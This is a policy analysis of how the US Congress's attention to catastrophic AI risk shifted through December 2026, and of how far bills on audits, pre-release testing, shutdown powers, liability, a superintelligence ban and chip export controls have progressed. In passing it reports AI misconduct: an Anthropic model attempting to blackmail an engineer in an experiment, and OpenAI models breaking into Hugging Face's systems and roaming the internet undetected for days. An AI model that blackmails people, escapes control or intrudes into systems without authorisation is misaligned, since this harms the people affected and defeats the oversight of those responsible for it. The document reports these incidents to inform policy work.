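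Committees kept discussing AI, but the topics changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* describes the federal government's focus as shifting from safety under President Biden towards security under President Trump. K&L Gates' *Committees on Capitol Hill Continue Debate on Future of Emerging Technologies* (2025) reported that hearings had "renewed momentum" by April 2025. One was a Senate Armed Services session on using AI's cyber capabilities. In May, the Commerce Committee held a hearing on winning the AI race. Catastrophic risk had dropped out of most hearings, a change that a chart of hearings alone would not have shown.

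### The China hearing of June 2025

In June 2025, members of Congress again raised the risk of losing control of AI, at a hearing on China and why American AI must lead. The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which investigates but cannot advance bills, held the hearing. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a film clip and warned of a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country that lost control of its systems might create an independent superintelligent actor that the whole world would have to contain.

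Republicans raised similar worries. Neal Dunn of Florida asked about an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model tried to blackmail an engineer. When Anthropic's head of policy tried to reassure him by talking about safety testing, Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt a lot better. Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about AI systems that could do AI research themselves. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

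Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* called this mood "more durable" than that of spring 2023, but admitted this might be wishful thinking. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, went through the hearing member by member and found that most of the talk was still about beating China. Tokuda raised superintelligence only after two questions on other subjects, and left no time for an answer.

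The members' later behaviour partly tests Transformer's guess. Transformer named seven members who had raised safety concerns at the hearing. Three of them, Krishnamoorthi, Moran and Ro Khanna, signed a letter on frontier AI eleven months later, and Moran later sponsored a bill. The other four may have acted in ways that are harder to trace. Tracking named members takes more work than counting hearings, but it shows more directly whether concern lasts.

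### Mythos, the May letter and the Hugging Face incident

Raw Story credits the April 2026 news about Anthropic's Mythos model with ending a long period of inattention in Congress. By the end of that month, OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed House Homeland Security staff on the cyber threats from their new models. Axios described the briefing as one of the first of its kind.

The number of members who seemed concerned about AI at that month's House roundtable depends heavily on what counts as concern. Of the eight members named in Rep. Dave Min's published account, only Eli Crane asked directly whether AI might destroy us. Others worried about government data in chatbots, pornographic deepfakes, energy use, or AI systems that might refuse to let American forces take lethal action. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared an AI-run factory to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts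 could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, had no faith that Congress would adopt guardrails in time and feared that in ten years "the house is on fire".

Thirty-five House members wrote to the National Cyber Director on 13 May, in a letter published by Rep. Latta's office (2026). Most of their seven requests are about who should receive and check reports of the thousands of software flaws that Mythos had found, and who should fix the software. In the sixth, broader request, the members asked for a process for spotting sudden jumps in what models can do, including in AI research and development, because a model that helps build its successor could leave the government less time to respond.

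They did not mention extinction or loss of control, and they presented the request as sensible "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance". But automated AI research is central to many people's fears about superintelligence, and 35 members signed a letter about it without having to accept the rest of the argument. Only five of them are among the 21 members whom *What Washington Says About AGI* lists as taking AGI seriously. This small overlap is better evidence of spreading interest than the number of signers, although such a cautious letter was easy to sign.

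Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democratic and a Republican senator, had written to the same official in December about Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used Anthropic's AI to attack 30 organisations. The rise from two signatures on that letter to 35 on the May letter doesn't establish a trend, because the letters came from different chambers and nobody knows how many colleagues were asked to sign each one.

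OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face in July produced a faster response. On 23 July, Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident (Rep. Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed three incidents of its own. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats urged Speaker Johnson to schedule hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026).

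Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, led the main formal follow-up in the Senate. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that he sent OpenAI 16 questions in September on behalf of a subcommittee he chaired. Reuters' Rozen noted that several other lawmakers had sent similar requests. Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, about ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI, told the senators there was about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

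### The September surge

By then, Coxon's resignation on 8 September had drawn in far more senior people. Within a week, Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said lawmakers needed to "act urgently". Patty Murray, the top Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, joined the calls for new rules. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed leaders for a vote on their bill. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that the resignation was the main motive.

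Some of this activity would have happened anyway. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced his bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. On 9 September, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass safety legislation, according to a Punchbowl News report that LaCasse cites. Members who spoke up that week may have been responding to Coxon, to OpenAI's lobbying or to their colleagues.

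The approaching election also limited what Congress could pass during the surge. By 28 September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Congress was still interested in AI after the election. In early December, AP reported that several AI bills and discussion drafts, some bipartisan, had circulated in the preceding weeks, and that Sanders was calling AI development a national emergency. But AP also linked that week's urgency to hearings about the head of Nvidia and a suspected Chinese spy. That scandal is about whether powerful chips could reach China, so it could keep AI in the news without making anyone more worried about losing control of AI.

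### Different routes to a similar worry

The members who take the danger seriously did not all get there by the same reasoning, which affects what they will support.

Populist Republicans tend to distrust the technology companies. Hawley has said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", and he called OpenAI's conduct of the July test "reckless". Anna Paulina Luna of Florida and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee are in the same wing of the party. Evidence that a company behaved badly is likely to interest them more than a forecast about superintelligence. Several also object strongly to federal laws that would stop their states from regulating AI.

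Progressives distrust the same companies for a different reason, the concentration of wealth. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, from his Senate office, Sanders asks whether humans could lose control of the planet, among other questions about what AI will do to society. Casar and colleagues likewise moved from the hacking incidents to mass unemployment. Sanders and Casar have gone furthest, with a bill to ban superintelligence, but an advocate who works with them should expect to discuss jobs as well.

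Members who focus on national security think about what an enemy could do with AI. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, worries that criminals will use it to create pandemics. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has said that AI raises some of the same basic questions as nuclear weapons. Their positions are the hardest to infer, because the same fear can lead to opposite conclusions. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, has said that "all other risks will seem tame by comparison" if the country falls behind China.

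A few members have technical training. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, was among the first scientists to use neural networks to study particle collisions. He worries about AI because many of the strategies that living things have evolved are deceptive. Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer of Virginia is studying for a master's in machine learning. Beyer thinks even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction is worth attention because "one in a 1000 happens".

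Technical training doesn't reliably make legislators worry about AI, though. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and isn't on the LessWrong list. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat who trained as a lawyer and accountant, was giving speeches about the danger in 2007. In his office's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, he compares humanity's position to that of the Neanderthals when our ancestors arrived.

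### Has the issue split by party?

Advocates often say that AI safety isn't partisan. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a December 2026 podcast episode, Wiblin calls it "a lot less partisan in Congress than you might expect" and names Hawley, Blackburn and John Kennedy of Louisiana as Republicans who have led on it. He also says that almost 80 percent of Republican voters want safety rules even if they slow development.

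The LessWrong survey supports a weaker claim. It lists 21 members as taking AGI seriously, ten Republicans and eleven Democrats, counting Sanders, an independent, as a Democrat. It labels ten of the eleven Democrats as at least somewhat concerned about safety, compared with at most four of the ten Republicans, one of whom is marked only as "maybe". Most of the other Republicans on the list talk about beating China. The numbers are tiny and one person assigned the labels, but the parties seem to differ less on how powerful AI will become than on what there is to fear from it.

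In letters from 2025 and 2026, the party mix depends on the request. In one letter, Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, questioned officials of his own party's administration about reports that the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could no longer publish its findings. Sen. Budd's office (2026) released the letter in June.

| Date | Who signed | Subject |
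| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | One Democratic and one Republican senator | A cyberattack carried out largely by AI |
| May 2026 | 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats in the House | Software flaws found by AI, and jumps in capability |
| June 2026 | One Republican senator | Reports that CAISI had to stop publishing test results |
| August 2026 | 19 House Democrats | Hearings with the heads of AI companies |
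| September 2026 | One Republican senator | OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack |

The August letter is weak evidence of a split between the parties, because it criticised Congress's inaction and was sent to a Republican Speaker three months before an election. Few Republicans would have signed it, whatever they thought about AI. The May letter was polite, technical and addressed to an official, so it probably overstates how much the parties agree.

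The leaders' positions are more worrying for anyone who hopes to keep the issue nonpartisan. Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Johnson called AI "serious" but thought companies that wanted to slow down could do so without the government, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Jeffries wanted "decisive congressional action immediately". Voters who know little about AI safety may learn their party's position from statements like these.

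Each party is also divided internally. Luna's call for a special session contradicted Johnson, and Republicans who defend states' rights oppose leaders who want to block state AI laws. Among Democrats, Sanders wants a ban, while others prefer safety reviews and incident reports. Sanders and Steve Bannon, the populist Trump ally, spoke separately at the same Washington event in September, and both called for restrictions on AI. Members of both parties are therefore receptive, but AI legislation is still partisan because the people who control the floor and the veto have taken sides.

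### Downs's cycle of attention

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs gave a reason to expect any alarm to fade. He described an "issue-attention cycle" that begins when a bad condition exists but worries only specialists. Some event then alarms the public, which also becomes confident that it can solve the problem quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, and they become discouraged or bored. A newer issue takes over, and the problem afterwards gets only occasional bursts of interest. But the agencies and programmes created during the alarm often survive, so the problem usually gets more attention than it did at the start.

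The years from 2023 to early 2025 fit this fairly well. The Senate went from holding forums on doomsday scenarios to issuing a report that mostly avoided the subject, as members turned to the consequences of falling behind China. The alarm also produced an institution that outlasted it, the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023 and the Trump administration kept under the name CAISI. In 2026, when the 35 House members wanted somebody to watch for jumps in AI capability, they could ask for CAISI by name.

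Downs's account explains the second alarm less well. He expected interest to revive occasionally, but these revivals would not normally exceed the original alarm. In 2026, however, Republican leaders were negotiating over a safety bill, which they had not done in 2023. Downs's main example was pollution, which changes more slowly than public interest in it. But AI models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, so Congress was partly reacting to a larger problem. If they keep improving, further alarms are likely even after this one fades.

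Downs thought an issue was most likely to fade if few people suffered from it, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it stopped being exciting. AI catastrophe meets the first two conditions, since nobody has yet suffered one and AI companies and their investors profit from rapid development. Whether it stays exciting depends on what the next models do. The first alarm lasted at least from May to December 2023. Only three months have passed since Coxon resigned, too few to show that the current alarm will last longer.

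### Was Hugging Face a focusing event?

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event more strictly than Kingdon had. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must cause harm, or reveal the possibility of greater harm, to a particular place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at practically the same time, so that officials and industry cannot settle on an explanation before anyone else knows what happened.

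The Hugging Face incident meets only part of this definition. It was sudden and suggested that much worse harm was possible, but the harm it did was limited to one company and hard to picture. It also seemed less rare after Anthropic disclosed its own incidents. And OpenAI knew about its models' role before the public did and gave the first account of it.

Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's effect depends heavily on whether organised groups are ready to use it. Scientists and engineers had long pressed for earthquake policy, and earthquakes gave them chances to advance it. No comparable group of experts pressed for hurricane policy, and hurricanes did less to change the debate in Congress. The response to the Hugging Face incident fits this pattern. The quickest legislative response came from Lieu, who had signed the 2023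 statement on extinction, and Moran, who had asked about automated AI research in 2025, so the incident gave both an occasion to act on an existing concern. It may have done more to widen the debate in August, since 18 of the 19 signatories of that month's letter had not signed the May letter.

Coxon's resignation is harder to explain. It harmed nobody and revealed no new incident, so it wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense, yet it affected party leaders more than a cyberattack had. One possible reason is that a person giving up a job is easier to understand than a software failure. Another is timing, since the July disclosure came shortly before the August recess and the resignation shortly before Congress returned. Amodei's essay followed within days. The resignation might have had little effect without the July incident, and nobody can now separate these causes.

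### Telling a learned change from a reaction to news

In a later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland asked whether policymakers learn from disasters or merely respond to them. He looked for a connection between what went wrong and the ideas people debated and adopted afterwards.

By that standard, a member who calls for a kill switch after the Hugging Face incident has learned only part of the lesson. According to Casar and colleagues, OpenAI's model reportedly roamed the internet for days before anyone noticed, and Anthropic took months to detect its incidents. A shutdown order is useless while nobody knows the system has escaped. A member who has studied the incidents should also be asking how companies monitor their tests and how soon they must report a failure. An advocate can find out whether a member understands this by asking the office in a meeting what it thinks went wrong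 in July.

Another useful check is what a member did when AI was out of the headlines. Moran asked about automated research in June 2025, signed the May 2026 letter before the Hugging Face incident, and introduced a bill after it. Each step took more effort than the last, and the first two could not have been reactions to the incident. A member whose first recorded comments on the subject came in the second week of September 2026 may be just as sincere, but it is too early to tell whether that interest will last.

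A former opponent changing position is stronger evidence of change than another speech from a supporter. Cruz backed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, so his work on a catastrophic-risk bill in September 2026 is more surprising than anything Sanders said that month. Cruz's work began within days of a burst of news, but if he still wants such a bill in 2027, when he will be in the minority and public attention may have moved on, he has probably changed his mind.

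The number of hearings will be a poor measure of Congress's interest in AI in 2027. Democrats who complained about the lack of hearings will be setting the schedule, so the number is likely to rise whether or not members' views change. A decision to commit staff and money to the subject would be a better sign. House Democrats have discussed a select committee on AI with subpoena power, which Foster and Lieu support and Jeffries is reportedly open to, but members of the committees that already oversee AI may resist losing jurisdiction. Senators have not decided whether to create their own committee. A committee with permanent staff would have a reason to keep asking questions even when there was no recent news such as a model escaping or someone resigning.

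## Choosing the proposal: how far each kind of safety measure has got in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed most of the obvious AI safety measures, and some have got much further than others. By 4 December 2026, neither chamber had passed any of the leading bills that would make private companies report on, test or shut down frontier models, and Senate talks on a separate draft by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had failed. Limits on selling AI chips to China, which don't restrict what American developers build, were close to becoming law.

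| Kind of measure | Leading example | Main sponsors | Furthest stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency and incident reporting | FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | In House committees, with no hearing by mid-September 2026 |
| Independent audits | FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | The same |
| Government evaluation before release | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced in 2025; sponsors were seeking a floor vote in September 2026 |
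| Shutdown requirements | AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Liability | AI LEAD Act | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | Introduced, as of February 2026 |
| Chip export controls | AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | Mast (R) and Banks (R) on OVERWATCH; Warren (D) backs all three | Negotiators have reportedly agreed to put them in the final defense bill |
| Pause or ban | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Introduced in September 2026 |

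The last column is a poor guide to how hard a sponsor is working on a bill, because the sponsor of an introduced bill may press the committee chair about it every week or may have forgotten it. A bill's stage can also change overnight at the end of a session, so anyone citing it should check congress.gov first.

### The FRONTIER Act, from June to November

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican with a master's degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have written the most detailed of these bills, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They released it as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they were following it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive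 Discussion Draft* (2026). Each violation could have cost them $1 million per day. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, a displacement of state law known as preemption.

Reaction to the draft focused mainly on preemption. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters. It lists Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, among the critics of its preemption clause. Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a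 state floor with a federal ceiling".

The draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as a single bill, so the sponsors divided it. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. One of the six, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, said in a statement from Lori Trahan's office that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

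The bill applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only very large training runs reach. Developers that earn and spend more fall into higher tiers, each of which adds duties to those of the tiers below. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office gives the thresholds.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
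| --- | --- | --- |
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from models in use only inside the company |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Retain an independent verification organisation that can see unredacted records at any time |

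The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its own framework. The verification organisation has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model could help with a weapon, carry out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful oversight, or escape its developer's control. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk.

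This test sets no upper limit on the risk. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits, and the model has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so on a literal reading the model passes.

A verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension order lasts 45 days and a final one lasts 90. The Secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations are criminal. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order.

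This version won over some of the June critics. Public Knowledge endorsed it, according to a statement archived by Capitol Releases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he thought passing it looked like "a pretty heavy lift". His comment comes from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise from Lori Trahan's office. It leaves out the bill's opponents, but several of the people it quotes also asked for changes.

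Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, had larger objections. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, pointed out that preemption would take effect immediately and never expire, while the market for private auditors would take years to develop. He also objected that a developer would do its own cost-benefit analysis before releasing a dangerous model. The bill also gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, although Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill with Senator Chuck Grassley.

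Trahan published an outline of a rewrite on 19 November that addresses several of these complaints. It replaces the preemption clause with floor preemption, which overrides only state laws less protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It also adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the largely automated use of AI to develop its own successors, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

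According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), the outline also toughens the independent assessments. It lowers the spending threshold for them from $10 billion to $5 billion, and assessors work on site with access to internal models and staff. Companies choose their assessors at first, but the Commerce Department chooses them once it has licensed enough. The department can also order a company to fix a persistent problem. Trahan has not released the full text, where many of the disputes over wording will arise.

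Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. His caution is understandable, because the promise of a single national standard had helped attract support. Houchin backed the June draft to avoid "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, and Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, made a similar point in July. If the federal rules were only a floor, companies would also have to obey any stricter state rules. Trahan may be able to pass her version through the new House without Republican votes. But Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and Trump would still have to sign the bill.

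### Testing before release and power to shut a model down

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, which relies on private assessors, Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the government do the testing, through a new programme at the Department of Energy, which already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of models above the same 10²⁶ threshold would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day. The department would test for loss of control and for misuse by adversaries, then recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

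As introduced, the bill sets no pass mark. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in testing, and Congress would then have to decide whether to act. The bill is therefore milder than its penalties suggest, and an advocate can honestly present it to a cautious office as a way to gather evidence. An office that wants the government to be able to block a release needs a stronger bill.

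The main alternative is voluntary testing, which the administration prefers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that just before the June draft appeared, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Supporters of compulsory testing haven't agreed on who should do it. In July, Mark Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee's top Democrat, proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). But his wider AI framework gives the lead on testing to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each choice of agency tends to bring in a different committee chair, so the disagreement is a bigger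 obstacle for supporters than it might seem.

Lieu and Moran's Kill Switch Act is the easiest of the bills to explain. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill targets a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer didn't intend. Lieu plans to push it again next year. Moran now also helps lead a new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose more than two dozen members are natural potential cosponsors. The bill appeals to members who want an emergency power without a permanent regulator. Its most likely opponents are members who share Speaker Johnson's view that companies can slow down without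 the government.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would naturally complement a shutdown power, but the Act conflicts with the shutdown bill. FRONTIER would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. To pass both bills, Congress would have to decide whether Commerce or Homeland Security is in charge.

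Liability would need no new regulator. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would let people sue developers whose AI systems harmed them. It had not moved past introduction when Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed it in February. Since then, Hawley and Chris Murphy of Connecticut have proposed making companies liable for hacking by their AI agents, and Trahan has a similar bill. The threat of lawsuits can make a company more careful about harms it expects to pay for, but it is a much weaker deterrent against a catastrophe, because the damages could exceed everything the company owns and, in the worst case, nobody would be left to sue. Senator Lummis has instead proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits if they meet certain conditions.

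### The Sanders-Casar ban

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Developers would then have to submit their plans before building a model and get the department's approval before releasing it publicly. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

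The bill covers more than its name implies, because the ban extends to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, also mentions the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secure systems without authorisation. AI models can already do some of this. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and developers use their own models for research. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a legislative director will want to know which products now on sale it would make illegal. An advocate should get an answer from the sponsors' staff before recommending the bill.

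Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, cosponsored it, and news reports say he plans his own bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards is in place. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Michigan Senate seat in November, built on the ban in his own proposals. The prominent backers so far are on the left. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said "a more measured approach" was necessary, though it said Sanders and Casar deserved credit. Trump said that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Some critics in the technology industry and elsewhere object to any compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

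### Chip controls and the defense bill

Congress has come much closer to restricting who can buy AI chips. Its first serious attempt was the GAIN AI Act, which would have made American chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, got it through the Senate in October 2025 as part of that year's defense bill. Negotiators then removed it amid White House opposition, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

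Three bills took its place in 2026. The AI OVERWATCH Act would originally have let Congress review chip sales as it reviews major arms sales, with 30 days to block a license. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, endorsed a post attacking it for limiting the president's authority. The version now in the defense package would instead block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would limit Chinese companies' use of such chips in overseas data centers. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking exported chips. The MATCH Act, which covers the machines that make chips, would direct American officials to negotiate with allies first and then to apply US controls to foreign manufacturers.

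The chip restrictions looked uncertain in the summer. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July over Iran and the size of the budget, and on 22 July the House passed its defense bill 219 to 206 without comparable restrictions. The scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, followed in the autumn. His return to the job after Trump lobbied the board gave the chip bills new momentum, and both Johnson and Jeffries supported adding restrictions.

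On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the three bills the last approval they needed to enter the final package, according to unnamed people familiar with the negotiations cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. By the next day, the negotiators had not published the package. Both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump had to sign it.

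Opponents have a serious case. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions to keep American technology from China. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and he expects chip buyers to avoid American technology too. The chip industry's trade association called the required security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", although Nvidia announced this week that it would require some overseas customers to use its own tracking software.

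Whether chip controls count as AI safety measures is also debatable. Slowing Chinese developers could give American ones more room to slow down, and a government that knows where advanced chips are would find it easier to verify a future treaty. But many members support the controls because they want the United States to build more powerful AI first, so a vote for the defense bill will be very weak evidence that a member fears losing control of AI.

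### What the measures that moved have in common

The chip bills have several advantages that should help them pass, although the GAIN AI Act had the same ones in 2025 and failed. They give new work to the Commerce Department, which has licensed exports for decades, and their supporters can defend them on national-security grounds. They also need little federal spending compared with the rest of the defense bill, which Congress expects to pass every year.

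Company consent doesn't explain the difference either, since Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act and the industry also resisted chip tracking in 2026. The most visible change was in Nvidia's standing in Washington. Trump had also spoken repeatedly in favour of keeping Blackwell chips from China, so OVERWATCH was close to his own position, whereas White House officials had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act. Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill gives it a route through Congress, but the president and a determined company can still get it removed.

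The House defense bill would also set up a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents at the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Incident reporting has therefore passed one chamber, but only for the government's own use of AI. The FRONTIER Act's version for private companies was still waiting for a hearing in September. If the Pentagon programme survives the final negotiations, a modest next step would be to extend it to developers that sell frontier models to the military.

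Smaller measures have had an easier time. By February, the House had passed bills to help small businesses use AI and to have Homeland Security assess each year how terrorists might use it. These bills cost little and mostly give tasks to agencies. The one enacted law on Steptoe's list, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, makes platforms remove non-consensual sexual images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours. Unlike those bills, it puts a duty on companies, and it has nothing to do with national security, but the victims are easy to picture and large platforms, including Meta, endorsed it.

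These cases are too few to prove what makes a measure succeed. The Kill Switch Act has a familiar agency, a security reason and a sponsor from each party, yet it has not moved past introduction. However, it is only four months old, and members spent much of that time campaigning. Sponsors who expect to win may also be more likely to choose a cheap measure and a familiar agency. The pattern can still help drafters choose between designs that would reduce the danger equally. The better choice is probably the one that an existing office can run and a defense committee can claim jurisdiction over.

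### How much to ask for

Anyone choosing among these proposals has to decide whether to ask for what might pass or for what the danger seems to require. The argument for asking for what might pass is that even a limited law would give officials information and powers they don't have now. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would hear about risks from models that a company uses only internally, and they could suspend a model in an emergency. After the next incident, Congress could strengthen a working system instead of starting again, as members in 2026 could turn to the AI testing centre left over from 2023. Limited measures are also closer to agreement. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing.

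However, a company could obey all those rules and still build something it can't control. Auditors can report that nobody knows how to make a system safe, but they may have no power to stop its developer from training it. Passing a modest bill may also make further legislation less likely, because members can say they have dealt with AI. Some details of the FRONTIER Act would make later action harder. The July version permanently limits the states, and its summary describes a power for officials to raise the computing threshold but none to lower it. Dangerous models could fall outside the law if developers learn to build them with less computing.

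People who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone have good reason to prefer the ban, because it addresses that danger and they don't have to present an audit as a solution they don't believe in. A ban might also help even if it doesn't pass, since it makes compulsory testing look like a compromise and lets a safety group call its own position moderate. El-Sayed's proposals suggest that other politicians are willing to build on the idea, and voters can learn from a senator's bill that stopping is an option.

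But the ban could also make moderate bills harder to support. A Republican who favours audits may have to explain to primary voters why Sanders wants to regulate the same companies. Jacobson and colleagues' state case studies suggest that advocates do best when an issue isn't already partisan, and a bill whose best-known sponsors are progressives could make AI safety partisan. Members who dislike the bill's broad definitions may also become more suspicious of the next safety proposal.

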